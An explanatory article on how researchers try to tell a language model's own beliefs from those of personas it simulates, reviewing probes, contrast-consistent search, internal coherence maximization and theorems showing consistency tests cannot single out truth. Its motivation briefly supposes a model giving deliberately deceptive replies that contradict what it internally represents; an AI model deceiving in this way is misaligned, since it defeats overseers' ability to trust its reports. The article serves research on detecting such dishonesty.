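# Distinguishing a model's own beliefs from the beliefs of personas it simulates

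## What does it mean for a model to hold a belief rather than represent someone else's?

A large language model is a neural network that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. In pre-training, developers adjust the network's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts well across a huge collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads. In post-training, they adjust the weights further so that the network answers questions the way a helpful assistant would. People wrote most of the pre-training text, and people are often wrong, so predicting their writing well requires information about both the world and what each writer thinks. To find out what a model itself takes to be true, researchers have to separate these two kinds of information, which is hard.

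Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give examples of what a model needs in order to predict text. To continue a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?", it needs something like the method of long multiplication, and to continue a chess game, it needs the rules of chess. Continuing a story can depend on what each character knows. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and the model continues with David writing a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a network learns to simulate personas. Here the word covers any speaker or character, real or invented, whose words and views a model predicts or produces. On their account, the assistant that talks to users is also a persona.

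Training a model to predict text also rewards it for repeating people's mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested the language models of the time on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. Asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is likely given the training text. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Those scores are out of date, and developers now reward accurate answers in post-training. But pre-training still rewards learning misconceptions, because a model that hadn't learned the knuckle myth would be worse at predicting what the many people who repeat it write.

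*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tests how well a small network can learn to track authors from text without author labels. Andreas generated an encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles by three types of author. One type believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed both sets, including the propositions that contradicted each other. After the network learned to predict these articles, most of the articles it wrote kept to one viewpoint, with 31% fitting an A-type author and 33% a B-type. A simple classifier could recover the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. The network had learned to track what different authors believed, but its training text gave it no reason to favour A or B itself.

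Real text does give such reasons, because arithmetic and gravity work the same way no matter who is writing. Andreas also gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf drop in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt said that Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted they would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat predicted the ball would land first, then added that Pat was wrong.

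### Activations and probes

As a network processes a text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers, called activations. They are different from the weights: the weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every text. A probe is a small classifier that reads some property off the activations. The commonest kind computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations at one point in the network, w is a list of coefficients of the same length, b is a single number, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A researcher usually fits w and b on examples with known labels and leaves the language model untouched. If the probe then works on fresh examples, the activations carry the property in an easily readable form. Whether the model makes any use of it is a separate matter.

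Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes to look for two points of view at once. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. They gave such stories to Mistral-7B, a small open model, together with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". They trained one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true in the story and another to predict whether the character would believe it. Probes on many parts of the network predicted the truth accurately. Most did no better than chance at predicting the character's belief, but a group in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy.

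The model was bad at using this information. It named the character's belief correctly in 95% of the stories where she saw the change, but in only 33% of those where she missed it. Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations along the direction for "she believes it and it is false". Accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on the stories where she missed the change and fell from 95% to 85% on the others, so the directions the probes found do affect the model's answers.

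In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied cases where a character's belief differs from reality. Given "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red", models with about 7 billion parameters or more answer blue when asked what Anna believes and red when asked about the cup. The 3-billion-parameter models they tried on a related task were unreliable. By copying small slices of activations from one text into another, they found that the network stores the colour in one place and selects whether to report the believed or the real colour in another, where the question is asked. The stored colour isn't marked as belief or reality. A slice fitted to control answers about Anna's belief kept 89 to 95% of its effect on answers about the cup.

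A model's representation of a character's beliefs seems less stable than its representation of an all-knowing reader's view. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that irrelevant changes in wording shift representations of other people's beliefs, while representations of the all-knowing view stay fairly stable.

All of this concerns facts that a story supplies. A probe that detects that Noor's pitcher holds almond milk has recovered what is true in the story, but this doesn't show what the network takes to be true of the actual world.

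### Own beliefs and attributed beliefs

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, look for whatever in a model's weights causes it to make consistently successful predictions. This works as a practical definition of a model's own beliefs if it is limited to information about the world, because information about what people believe, such as that many worry about their knuckles, also helps a model predict successfully. From here on, a model's own belief means what its internal information about the world implies is true, provided that this information is what makes its predictions consistently successful. An attributed belief is what the model represents some human, character or other agent as believing. A model's own belief can be false, since information that is reliable in general can be wrong on a particular point. Some researchers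 doubt that models have beliefs of their own. Andreas expects none in a network trained on text by people who contradict one another, and Marks and colleagues warn that attributing beliefs to the network, as opposed to its characters, may be fraught.

A model's statements alone do not show what it believes in this sense. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, play historical figures such as Darwin. They then probed it on claims the figure would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training the model on 300 in-character answers per figure raised the outdated claims' scores by only 0.05, although the model gave the character's identity in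 about 98% of test answers. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as a shorthand and acknowledge that their probe may measure something related, such as how likely a sentence is to appear in text.

Probe readings can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe for factual answers on Google's Gemma 3, then replayed a conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness. On questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", the probe's scores for factual and non-factual answers reversed, while its scores for answers to basic science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's weights had not changed. Perhaps the probe had always measured which answers suited the role, or perhaps the network holds no steady view on such questions. Either way, anyone who claims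 that a model holds a belief has to specify the context in which they measured it.

### Three questions and four sets of answers

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose the named character is Alice, a rheumatologist in a novel who keeps up with her field and is suspicious of new drugs. The entries below are hypothetical and show a pattern.

| Question | Truth | Model's own belief | Typical human's belief | Alice's belief |
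|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconception: does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Specialist fact: do urate crystals in the joints cause gout? | Yes | Yes | Unsure | Yes |
| Beyond anyone today: would this untested molecule slow arthritis in most patients? | Has an answer, but nobody knows it | Yes | No opinion | No |

A researcher with a medical textbook can quickly rule out the typical human's column, which is wrong about knuckles and has no answer on gout. But the researcher can't use the textbook to tell the model's own belief from Alice's, because both are correct about knuckles and gout. They differ only on the molecule, where there is nothing to check them against. A clinical trial would eventually supply the answer, but the reason for asking the model was to learn something before the trial.

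Longer tests have the same problem. If the model's own beliefs and Alice's differ on 2 questions in every 100, a method that returns Alice's answers can score at most two points above or below one that returns the model's own. Alice's answers could also be the ones that score higher. In the table, the model is right about everything that can be checked, but if it had learned some false information about gout, Alice's column would match the textbook better than the model's own, and a researcher who picked the more accurate column would pick hers.

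### Why anyone wants a method without labels

Fitting a probe to human-labelled answers does not isolate the model's own beliefs, because the labels record what people think. Where the labellers share a misconception, fitting pulls the probe towards the typical human's answers. Where they are right, their labels match Alice's answers as well as the model's, so the probe could be tracking either. They cannot label the question about the molecule at all. Farquhar and colleagues also see a conceptual problem, because nobody currently has a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as distinct from what we know or think it knows.

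One could still fit the probe on easy questions, and it might carry over to hard ones. But it might instead have learned to output whatever a human observer would conclude, a possibility known as the human simulator. Its answers to the easy questions would be the same in both cases.

The distinction between holding a belief and representing someone else's matters most on hard questions. Farquhar and colleagues want access to a model's knowledge so that people can detect dishonesty, meaning text that contradicts information the model carries, and can better judge actions they would struggle to assess unaided. Asking the model is not enough, because its reply may repeat a misconception or be deliberately deceptive.

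These considerations explain why *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), the paper that started this line of work, frames its problem as it does. Given a pre-trained model and a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" or "Is 22+59=237?", the task is to answer each question correctly using only the model's internal representations. The method cannot rely on human labels or on the model outputting correct answers. The stated goal is true answers, which researchers can score only on questions that somebody can already answer.

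Dropping the labels removes the bias towards what the labellers think, but it also leaves nothing to identify whose answers the method has found. The method returns one set of answers, like a column of the table without its heading. Its users then have to show that the answers are the model's own and not Alice's, including on questions like the one about the molecule, where they have no answers to check them against.

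## How can consistency be used to look for beliefs without labels?

Without labels, a researcher needs some other property that the right answers must have, such as logical consistency. If "cats are mammals" is true, "cats are not mammals" must be false, and a researcher can check whether a set of answers follows this rule without knowing which answers are right. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt based a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS) on this rule in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They expected few features of a language model other than truth to satisfy the rule.

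### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

CCS starts from a list of yes-or-no questions. The researcher writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", to make a contrast pair. For the knuckle question, the pair is "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis? Yes" and the same text ending in "No". Exactly one of the two is right. Other opposites also work, such as "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of a film review.

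The researcher then runs the model on both texts and records its activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word), usually in the last layer. These are φ(x⁺) for the "Yes" text and φ(x⁻) for the "No" text. The two lists of numbers differ mainly because the texts end in different words and because only one text is right.

Only the second difference is useful, and the first can ruin the search. Suppose one activation is about 5 whenever a text ends in "Yes" and about −5 whenever it ends in "No". A probe that read this activation could score every "Yes" text near 1 and every "No" text near 0. It would never contradict itself, and it would answer yes to every question. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues average the activations over all the "Yes" texts (μ⁺) and over all the "No" texts (μ⁻), and subtract each average from its own half:

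φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

This normalisation turns the 5s and −5s into zeros. What remains should mostly reflect which text is right, though this isn't guaranteed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the subtraction as removing the most salient feature of the pairs, the one that stands out most strongly in the activations. Researchers who use CCS then implicitly assume that the next most salient feature is the knowledge they want.

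Normalisation can also remove part of the truth signal. Suppose another activation is 1 for every right text and −1 for every wrong one. If half the questions have the answer yes, the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts both average 0, so subtracting the averages changes nothing. But if 99 questions in 100 have the answer yes, the "Yes" texts average 0.98. Subtracting that leaves the 99 right ones at only 0.02, so almost no signal remains for those questions. The original experiments used only balanced sets of questions, and the researchers needed the correct answers to balance them. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can fail without that balance.

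The next step is a linear probe of the usual form, p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b), whose score for each text stands for the probability that the text is right. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the scores of the two texts in a pair, training looks for the θ and b that make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could satisfy it by scoring everything 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by penalising the lower score for being above zero. The confidence term alone would allow a probe to score everything 0. Together, the two terms push one score in each pair towards 1 and the other towards 0.

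To answer a question, CCS averages the two estimates of the probability that the answer is yes, p̃ = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)], and provisionally answers yes if the result is above 0.5. Some worked cases:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | p̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
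| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 0.55 |

A probe that gives every text the same score has a loss of at least 0.20, which it reaches when that score is 0.4. The last row shows a probe that rates both "Yes" and "No" as probably right. Its loss is high, although the average is still a weak yes.

The first two rows have the same loss and opposite answers. Swapping the two scores in every pair would flip all of a probe's answers but leave its loss unchanged. CCS therefore sorts the answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both possible assignments on the test questions and reported the more accurate one, so their scores could not fall below 50%. This uses a small amount of information from the labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) also used correct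 answers to choose the direction of its unsupervised probes.

In principle, we can tell which of the probe's two groups contains the false statements without using labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" must produce a false statement. The group the probe assigns that joint statement to is the false group. This works only if the model handles "and" reliably. A few questions with known answers would also identify the false group, since there are only two options. Neither check shows whose answers the probe has found. Alice, the fictional rheumatologist, would also reject a joint statement if she thought half of it was false.

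### What the original experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six older language models, including GPT-J and T5, and on ten datasets. The tasks included judging whether a review was positive, naming the topic of a news story and choosing the more plausible ending to a short story. They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which gives the model no worked examples and takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and zero-shot prompting 67.2%. These averages exclude T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. A probe fitted to the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the activations held much readable information that CCS missed.

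"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also tries to separate what a model knows from what it outputs. The test prompts began with a series of absurd answers, including a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, meant to make the model imitate them and answer wrongly. This worked on only one model, UnifiedQA, whose zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the strange text may have just confused the model. The result is decent evidence that CCS does more than copy a model's outputs, but weaker evidence that the model believed one thing and wrote another.

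Probes trained on one task also worked on others. Those trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly above the average for probes trained and tested on the same task. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that models may represent truth in a way that doesn't depend on the task.

None of these tests can distinguish a model's own beliefs from those it attributes to a character, because nearly any character it might simulate would agree that "I loved this movie" is a positive review.

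The consistency loss also mattered less than the contrast pairs. Burns and colleagues tried a much simpler method on the same normalised activations. They subtracted the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations for each question, then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. Each question's answer depended on which side of zero its difference fell along that direction. This method averaged 70.1% accuracy, more than 98% of CCS's, without any explicit rule about negation. A related method, which looks for a direction along which the questions form two tight clusters, averaged 70.2%.

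Some algebra explains why the results are so close. For any direction, let u be the position of a question's "Yes" text along it and v the position of its "No" text. Normalisation makes both average zero, so the variance of the difference is

Var(u − v) = mean(u²) + mean(v²) − 2 · mean(uv)

The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when u and v have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA on contrast pairs therefore favors roughly the same properties as the CCS loss. Since PCA returns whatever varies most between the two versions of a question, this similarity also shows how much both methods depend on salience.

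### Searching for labels that predict one another

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) look for consistency in a set of labels instead of in the activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), starts with unlabelled claims and searches for the set of true/false labels that the model scores as most coherent overall. They then fine-tune the model on those labels, or put the labelled claims in its prompt as examples.

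ICM gives a complete labelling D the score

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I(D)

The sum measures mutual predictability. To compute it, Wen and colleagues hide one label at a time, show the model all the other labelled claims and record the probability it gives to the hidden label. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both marked true. α, which they usually set to 50, controls the balance between the two parts.

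The ICM paper illustrates this with two pairs of claims about harmlessness. One pair is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the reverse. The other is that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which cuts the possible labellings from sixteen to four. Two of those four favour honesty in one pair and cheating in the other, and they score badly because the labels in one pair don't help the model predict those in the other. The remaining two are the labelling that favours honesty and correct code, and its opposite. The model assigns the first a higher probability because it has learned what "harmless" and "true" mean. ICM can therefore usually choose between a labelling and its opposite without being given any correct answers, which CCS can't do.

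Contradictions have little effect on the score. If the model gives each of the four labels a probability of 0.9, the predictability part of U is 50 × 4 × ln 0.9, or about −21. At 0.5 each, it is about −139. One contradictory pair costs only 2, because the formula counts it once in each order. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone left many contradictions in place, so their algorithm also repairs them directly:

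1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Pick another claim, favouring those that are logically tied to claims with labels. The search can also pick a claim that already has a label, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
3. Show the model the other labelled claims and give this one whichever label the model finds more probable.
4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
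5. Keep the change if U has gone up. If U has gone down by an amount d, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−d/T), then return to step 2.

The number T starts at 10 and shrinks during the search, so the algorithm accepts some bad moves early on and very few later. This approach, called simulated annealing, makes the search less likely to get stuck with a poor labelling. Accuracy on one test dropped only moderately when all the starting labels were wrong.

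Wen and colleagues ran ICM on Meta's Llama 3.1 models before any post-training. They compared it with CCS and with the same models given reference labels. For CCS, they reported results from the best layer and the better of the two directions. The reference labels were ordinary human annotations for the Alpaca task and the datasets' correct answers for the other tasks.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Reference labels |
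|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The blog task was included because models are much better at it than people. Human annotators got about 60% right, so ICM can reach answers that human labels would not have provided.

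They also trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. They used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 comparisons between replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and then trained the assistant against the reward model. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

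In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues took correct labels and randomly flipped some until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Llama models did worse with these labels as examples than with ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, better fit the model's own understanding of the task. That would mean the errors follow a pattern already in the model. But a persona's mistakes also follow a pattern, so this result does not show whether the understanding is the model's own or that of a persona it simulates.

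ICM fails when the concept it needs isn't salient to the model. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing connects the sun with the quality of a poem. Anthropic's summary of the work lists long inputs as another limit, since the labelled examples have to fit into a single prompt. The variant used for Claude avoids this limit by fine-tuning on most of the labels and predicting the rest.

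The TruthfulQA result seems the most relevant, because many of the dataset's false answers are popular misconceptions. A method that returned the typical human's beliefs should do badly on it, but ICM scored 90.9%. However, the consistency rule may have leaked some of the answers. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, point out that the rule showed the algorithm which responses to a question had the same correct label. For example, several responses might each name a different wrong city as the largest in Europe that isn't a capital. If the rule ties their labels together and the model recognises one as obviously wrong, the algorithm can label the others correctly even if the model has no information about them.

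### Bootstrapped prompting

Shrivastava and colleagues wanted to know how much of ICM was necessary, and they also had trouble reproducing it. With the published code and settings that ICM's authors confirmed, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Without correct labels to check against, a user wouldn't know when to stop. ICM is also slow, because scoring each new label means running the model again on all the claims labelled so far. Labelling n claims takes at least about n²/2 runs, or about 33,000 for 256 claims, which took hours on four high-end processors.

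Their main alternative, bootstrapped prompting, uses the model's own answers as examples:

1. Ask the model each question with no examples and record its answers.
2. Put eight of those questions and answers in the prompt as if they were correct, and ask all the questions again.
3. Put 128 of the new answers in the prompt and ask once more.

The number of runs grows linearly with the number of questions, and labelling 1,000 examples took about 40 minutes. Canavan and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Shrivastava's, say the labels are about as accurate as ICM's. On the blog task, the method did as well as prompting with correct labels when it kept only the model's most confident answers or removed contradictions between rounds.

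Shrivastava and colleagues found that examples with random labels closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. Random labels don't indicate which answers are right, so they presumably help by showing the model the kind of question and the form of the answer. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within a point of prompting with correct labels. On the maths task, random labels levelled off at about 61%, while correct ones reached about 68%, and bootstrapping needed at least two rounds to make much difference. Much of the improvement on these tasks therefore does not come from searching for a coherent set of beliefs.

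The comparison with correct labels also depends on how many labels are used. Fine-tuning on the full set of correct labels, more than ten times as many as Wen and colleagues used, added about ten points on the maths and Alpaca tasks. The unsupervised methods gained less, and in most cases did not improve at all. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats both ICM and bootstrapping as ways to find the set of answers with the highest joint probability under the pretrained model. Its theory predicts improvement when the pretrained model is already a good approximation to the process that produces the right answers. This condition plausibly holds for school mathematics, but it is much less certain for questions on which the training text confidently gives wrong answers.

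Shrivastava and colleagues have a similar worry. Their datasets were roughly balanced, every question had an objective answer, and no feature was more salient than the truth. They see no strong reason to expect such techniques to extract superhuman knowledge from very powerful models, because some false human beliefs are also consistent and salient.

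## Why do beliefs attributed to others pass the same consistency tests?

CCS assumes that few features of a model other than truth will satisfy its consistency objective. Two theorems by Farquhar and colleagues undercut this assumption, because any set of yes-or-no answers, true or not, can satisfy the objective perfectly. The theorems apply only to CCS, but personas are a problem for every test built from the rules of logic and probability, because a persona can follow those rules as well as the model itself can.

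### Every set of answers has a perfect probe

According to the first theorem, for any rule h that assigns yes (1) or no (0) to each question q, there is a probe that gives exactly the same answers as h and has the lowest possible CCS loss. The rule could assign the true answers, Alice's answers, or yes whenever the question has an even number of letters.

The proof constructs the probe. Give the "Yes" text of each question the score h and the "No" text the score 1 − h. Then:

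- The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
- The confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0.
- The probe's answer is p̃ = ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h.

The loss is a sum of squares, so no probe can do better than zero. The proof doesn't depend on what h is. There are about a million ways to answer 20 yes-or-no questions, and each has a probe with zero loss.

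Real probes can't output exactly 0 or 1, because σ only approaches those values. This makes little difference, since scores of 0.99 and 0.01 already have a loss of only 0.0001. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a probe that scores a pair 0.6 and 0.4 can lower its loss by changing the scores to 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the model is. A confident score from a CCS probe is therefore poor evidence of a confident belief.

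### Any imperfect probe has equally good rivals

The second theorem states that for any probe p and any set of target answers g, there is another probe that has the same loss as p and gives the answers g. So even if trained probes never reach zero loss, the low loss they do reach is not evidence that they are probes for truth.

To build it, go through the questions one at a time. Where p already gives the target answer, keep both of its scores. Where it doesn't, replace each score s with 1 − s. Farquhar and colleagues write this as a single formula, using a continuous version of "exclusive or":

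a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

The expression a ⊕ b equals a when b is 0 and 1 − a when b is 1. The new probe's scores are p ⊕ b, with b equal to 1 on the questions where p misses the target and 0 on the rest.

The proof needs a small correction to the CCS loss. The original confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻)², rewards scores near 0 but ignores scores near 1. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason for this bias, so they use a symmetric term instead:

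min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

On the questions where the scores stay the same, there is nothing to prove. On the others:

1. The consistency term is (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)². Replacing each score turns it into ((1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1)², which is (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)². Only the sign inside the brackets has changed, so the square is the same.
2. The confidence term uses the smallest of four numbers. The replacement swaps p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻, which leaves the same four numbers in a different order.
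3. The average becomes ½[(1 − p⁺) + p⁻] = 1 − p̃. If it was above 0.5 it is now below, and the reverse, so the answer changes.

For example, a pair scored 0.7 and 0.2 has a consistency term of 0.01, a confidence term of 0.04 and an average of 0.75, which means yes. Replacing the scores with 0.3 and 0.8 leaves both terms unchanged but lowers the average to 0.25, which means no. Under the original loss, the confidence term would have risen from 0.04 to 0.09, so the two pairs have exactly equal losses only with the correction.

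The published proof omits the case where p̃ is exactly 0.5. In that case, p̃ stays at 0.5 after the replacement, and the answer is still no. This hardly matters, because a trained probe will almost never give exactly that value.

### What a linear probe can express

The theorems treat a probe as a table that can hold any score for any text. An actual CCS probe computes its scores from the activations, using one coefficient per activation, and training has to find those coefficients. Farquhar and colleagues say they prove only that arbitrary probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express some of them, and training may never find others.

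A linear probe cannot produce every possible set of answers. For example, it can't answer yes to every question it was trained on. It answers yes when p⁺ is greater than p⁻, which requires θ · φ̃(x⁺) to be greater than θ · φ̃(x⁻). Normalisation makes the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations each average zero over the training questions. The difference between θ · φ̃(x⁺) and θ · φ̃(x⁻) therefore also averages zero, so it can't be positive for every question.

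More flexible probes don't have this limit. Levinstein and Herrmann ran CCS on LLaMA 30b, an early open model from Meta, using simple factual statements and their negations. Their probes had an extra layer of 100 units between the activations and the score. At two of the three depths they examined, scores averaged at least 0.97 for statements without a negation and below 0.04 for negated ones. The losses were only 0.009 and 0.003, but the accuracy was just 55% and 57%. The probes had mostly learned to detect negation, despite the normalisation.

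To track the truth, a probe has to detect whether the "Yes" or "No" at the end of a text matches the right answer, and to track the beliefs of a persona, Alice, it has to detect whether the ending matches her answer. A linear probe can't make either comparison itself, so the network must already have computed the match. If one activation represents whether Alice would say yes and another represents whether the text ends in "Yes", no weighted sum of the two is high when they agree and low when they disagree.

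There is some reason to think networks do this. A commenter on a post about the paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues suggests that a network gives such comparisons their own direction because they are useful in later computation. Normalisation removes the direction for the ending but leaves the one for the match. If this is right and a model works out Alice's views, a probe could detect whether she agrees with a text as easily as whether the text is true. Experiments that put a character's opinion in the text show that linear probes can pick up such features.

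The probe that training produces then depends on inductive biases, the tendencies that make a training procedure settle on one solution when many fit equally well. These biases depend on the prompt, the training algorithm and the model, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no robust argument that any of these favours the model's knowledge. In the post, they say that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who expects linear probes to find knowledge and not many other things. This seems fair, since the objective itself was supposed to pick out the truth. The theorems mean that the loss alone can't explain why CCS succeeds when it does, though they don't show that it fails in practice.

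### Adding more rules

The answers based on counting letters pass because CCS compares each question only with its own negation. A stricter test that also checked whether answers to different questions were consistent with each other would soon catch them.

Take two statements about the Moon:

- W: the Great Wall is visible from the Moon.
- N: no human structure is visible from the Moon.

The Wall is a human structure, so W and N can't both be true. Anyone with coherent credences (degrees of belief between 0 and 1) must therefore have P(W) + P(N) ≤ 1. Suppose a model's own credences are 0.02 for W and 0.97 for N, and it also represents a persona who accepts the popular myth.

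| Statement | Model's own credence | Persona's credence |
|---|---|---|
| W: the Great Wall is visible | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Another human structure is visible, but not the Wall | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| N: no human structure is visible | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| The Great Wall is not visible | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Some human structure is visible | 0.03 | 0.95 |

Both columns obey the negation rule, since 0.02 + 0.98 and 0.90 + 0.10 both equal 1. They also obey the rule for W and N, with totals of 0.99 and 0.95. If the Wall is visible then some human structure is, so the first row should never exceed the last, and it doesn't in either column. The rules would detect a probe that took W from the persona and N from the model, because 0.90 + 0.97 is 1.87, but they can't detect one that takes every value from the persona.

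No further rule of this kind would help. The first three rows cover every possibility and exclude one another, so their credences add up to 1 in each column. The credence for any other statement about these possibilities is the sum of the credences for those rows where it is true. Credences calculated this way can't break a rule of probability, whatever the first three numbers are.

The same reasoning works for any number of statements. A coherent set of credences divides a total weight of 1 among all the ways the world might be, and the credence in each statement is the total weight of the cases in which it is true. The rules for negation, conjunction, implication and probability all follow from this, however the weight is divided. If a model's own credences and those of a persona it represents are both coherent, both sets will pass any test based on such rules, no matter how many rules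 are added, because the rules exclude only incoherent sets.

With yes-or-no answers, there are four ways to answer W and N. Answering yes to both is logically inconsistent, which leaves three, one for each possibility in the first three rows of the table. A researcher needs to know something about the Moon to narrow these three to one.

Rules about learning from evidence don't help either. Suppose the model and the persona both read a report that is nine times as likely to exist if the Wall is invisible than if it is visible. By Bayes' rule, the persona's credence in W should fall from 0.90 to 0.50 and the model's from 0.02 to about 0.002. Both updates are correct given the starting credences, but the model and the persona still disagree.

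Levinstein and Herrmann reached the same general conclusion in 2023, arguing that checking coherence against all the axioms of probability would rule out some properties but come nowhere near isolating truth. Their formal illustration is weaker than the conclusion. It pairs "x is true and commonly believed" with "x is false or not commonly believed", whose probabilities add up to 1. But CCS compares x with its negation. If x is an obscure truth, neither x nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so a probe for this property would score both texts 0 and have a consistency term of 1, which means contrast pairs would rule it out. They would not rule out "believed by person X", another property on Levinstein and Herrmann's list, if X has coherent views on all the questions.

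Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed a wider standard of coherence in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). Under this standard, a belief-like representation should give consistent answers across logical combinations of sentences and across rewordings. If it rates "the cup is to the right of the dog" as likely, it should also rate "the dog is to the left of the cup" as likely. Herrmann and Levinstein still expect many other structures to pass, including ones that track what is true in some other possible world or what most Westerners believe.

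In the example of most Westerners, the beliefs may be inconsistent if they are decided by majority vote. Suppose one person believes both A and B, another believes only A, and a third believes only B. Two out of three believe A and two out of three believe B, but only one believes "A and B", so the majority view contradicts itself. The proportions of believers, ⅔, ⅔ and ⅓, are still coherent as probabilities. A stricter consistency test could therefore exclude the majority's yes-or-no answers without excluding the individuals' beliefs or the proportions.

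Real people can also pass a simple consistency test while getting a lot wrong. The blog task used by Wen and colleagues had a single, easy rule, that preferring A to B contradicts preferring B to A. The human labels never broke it, although only about 60% of them were correct. Because the rule is so easy to follow, this result is weak evidence of how people would do on a harder test.

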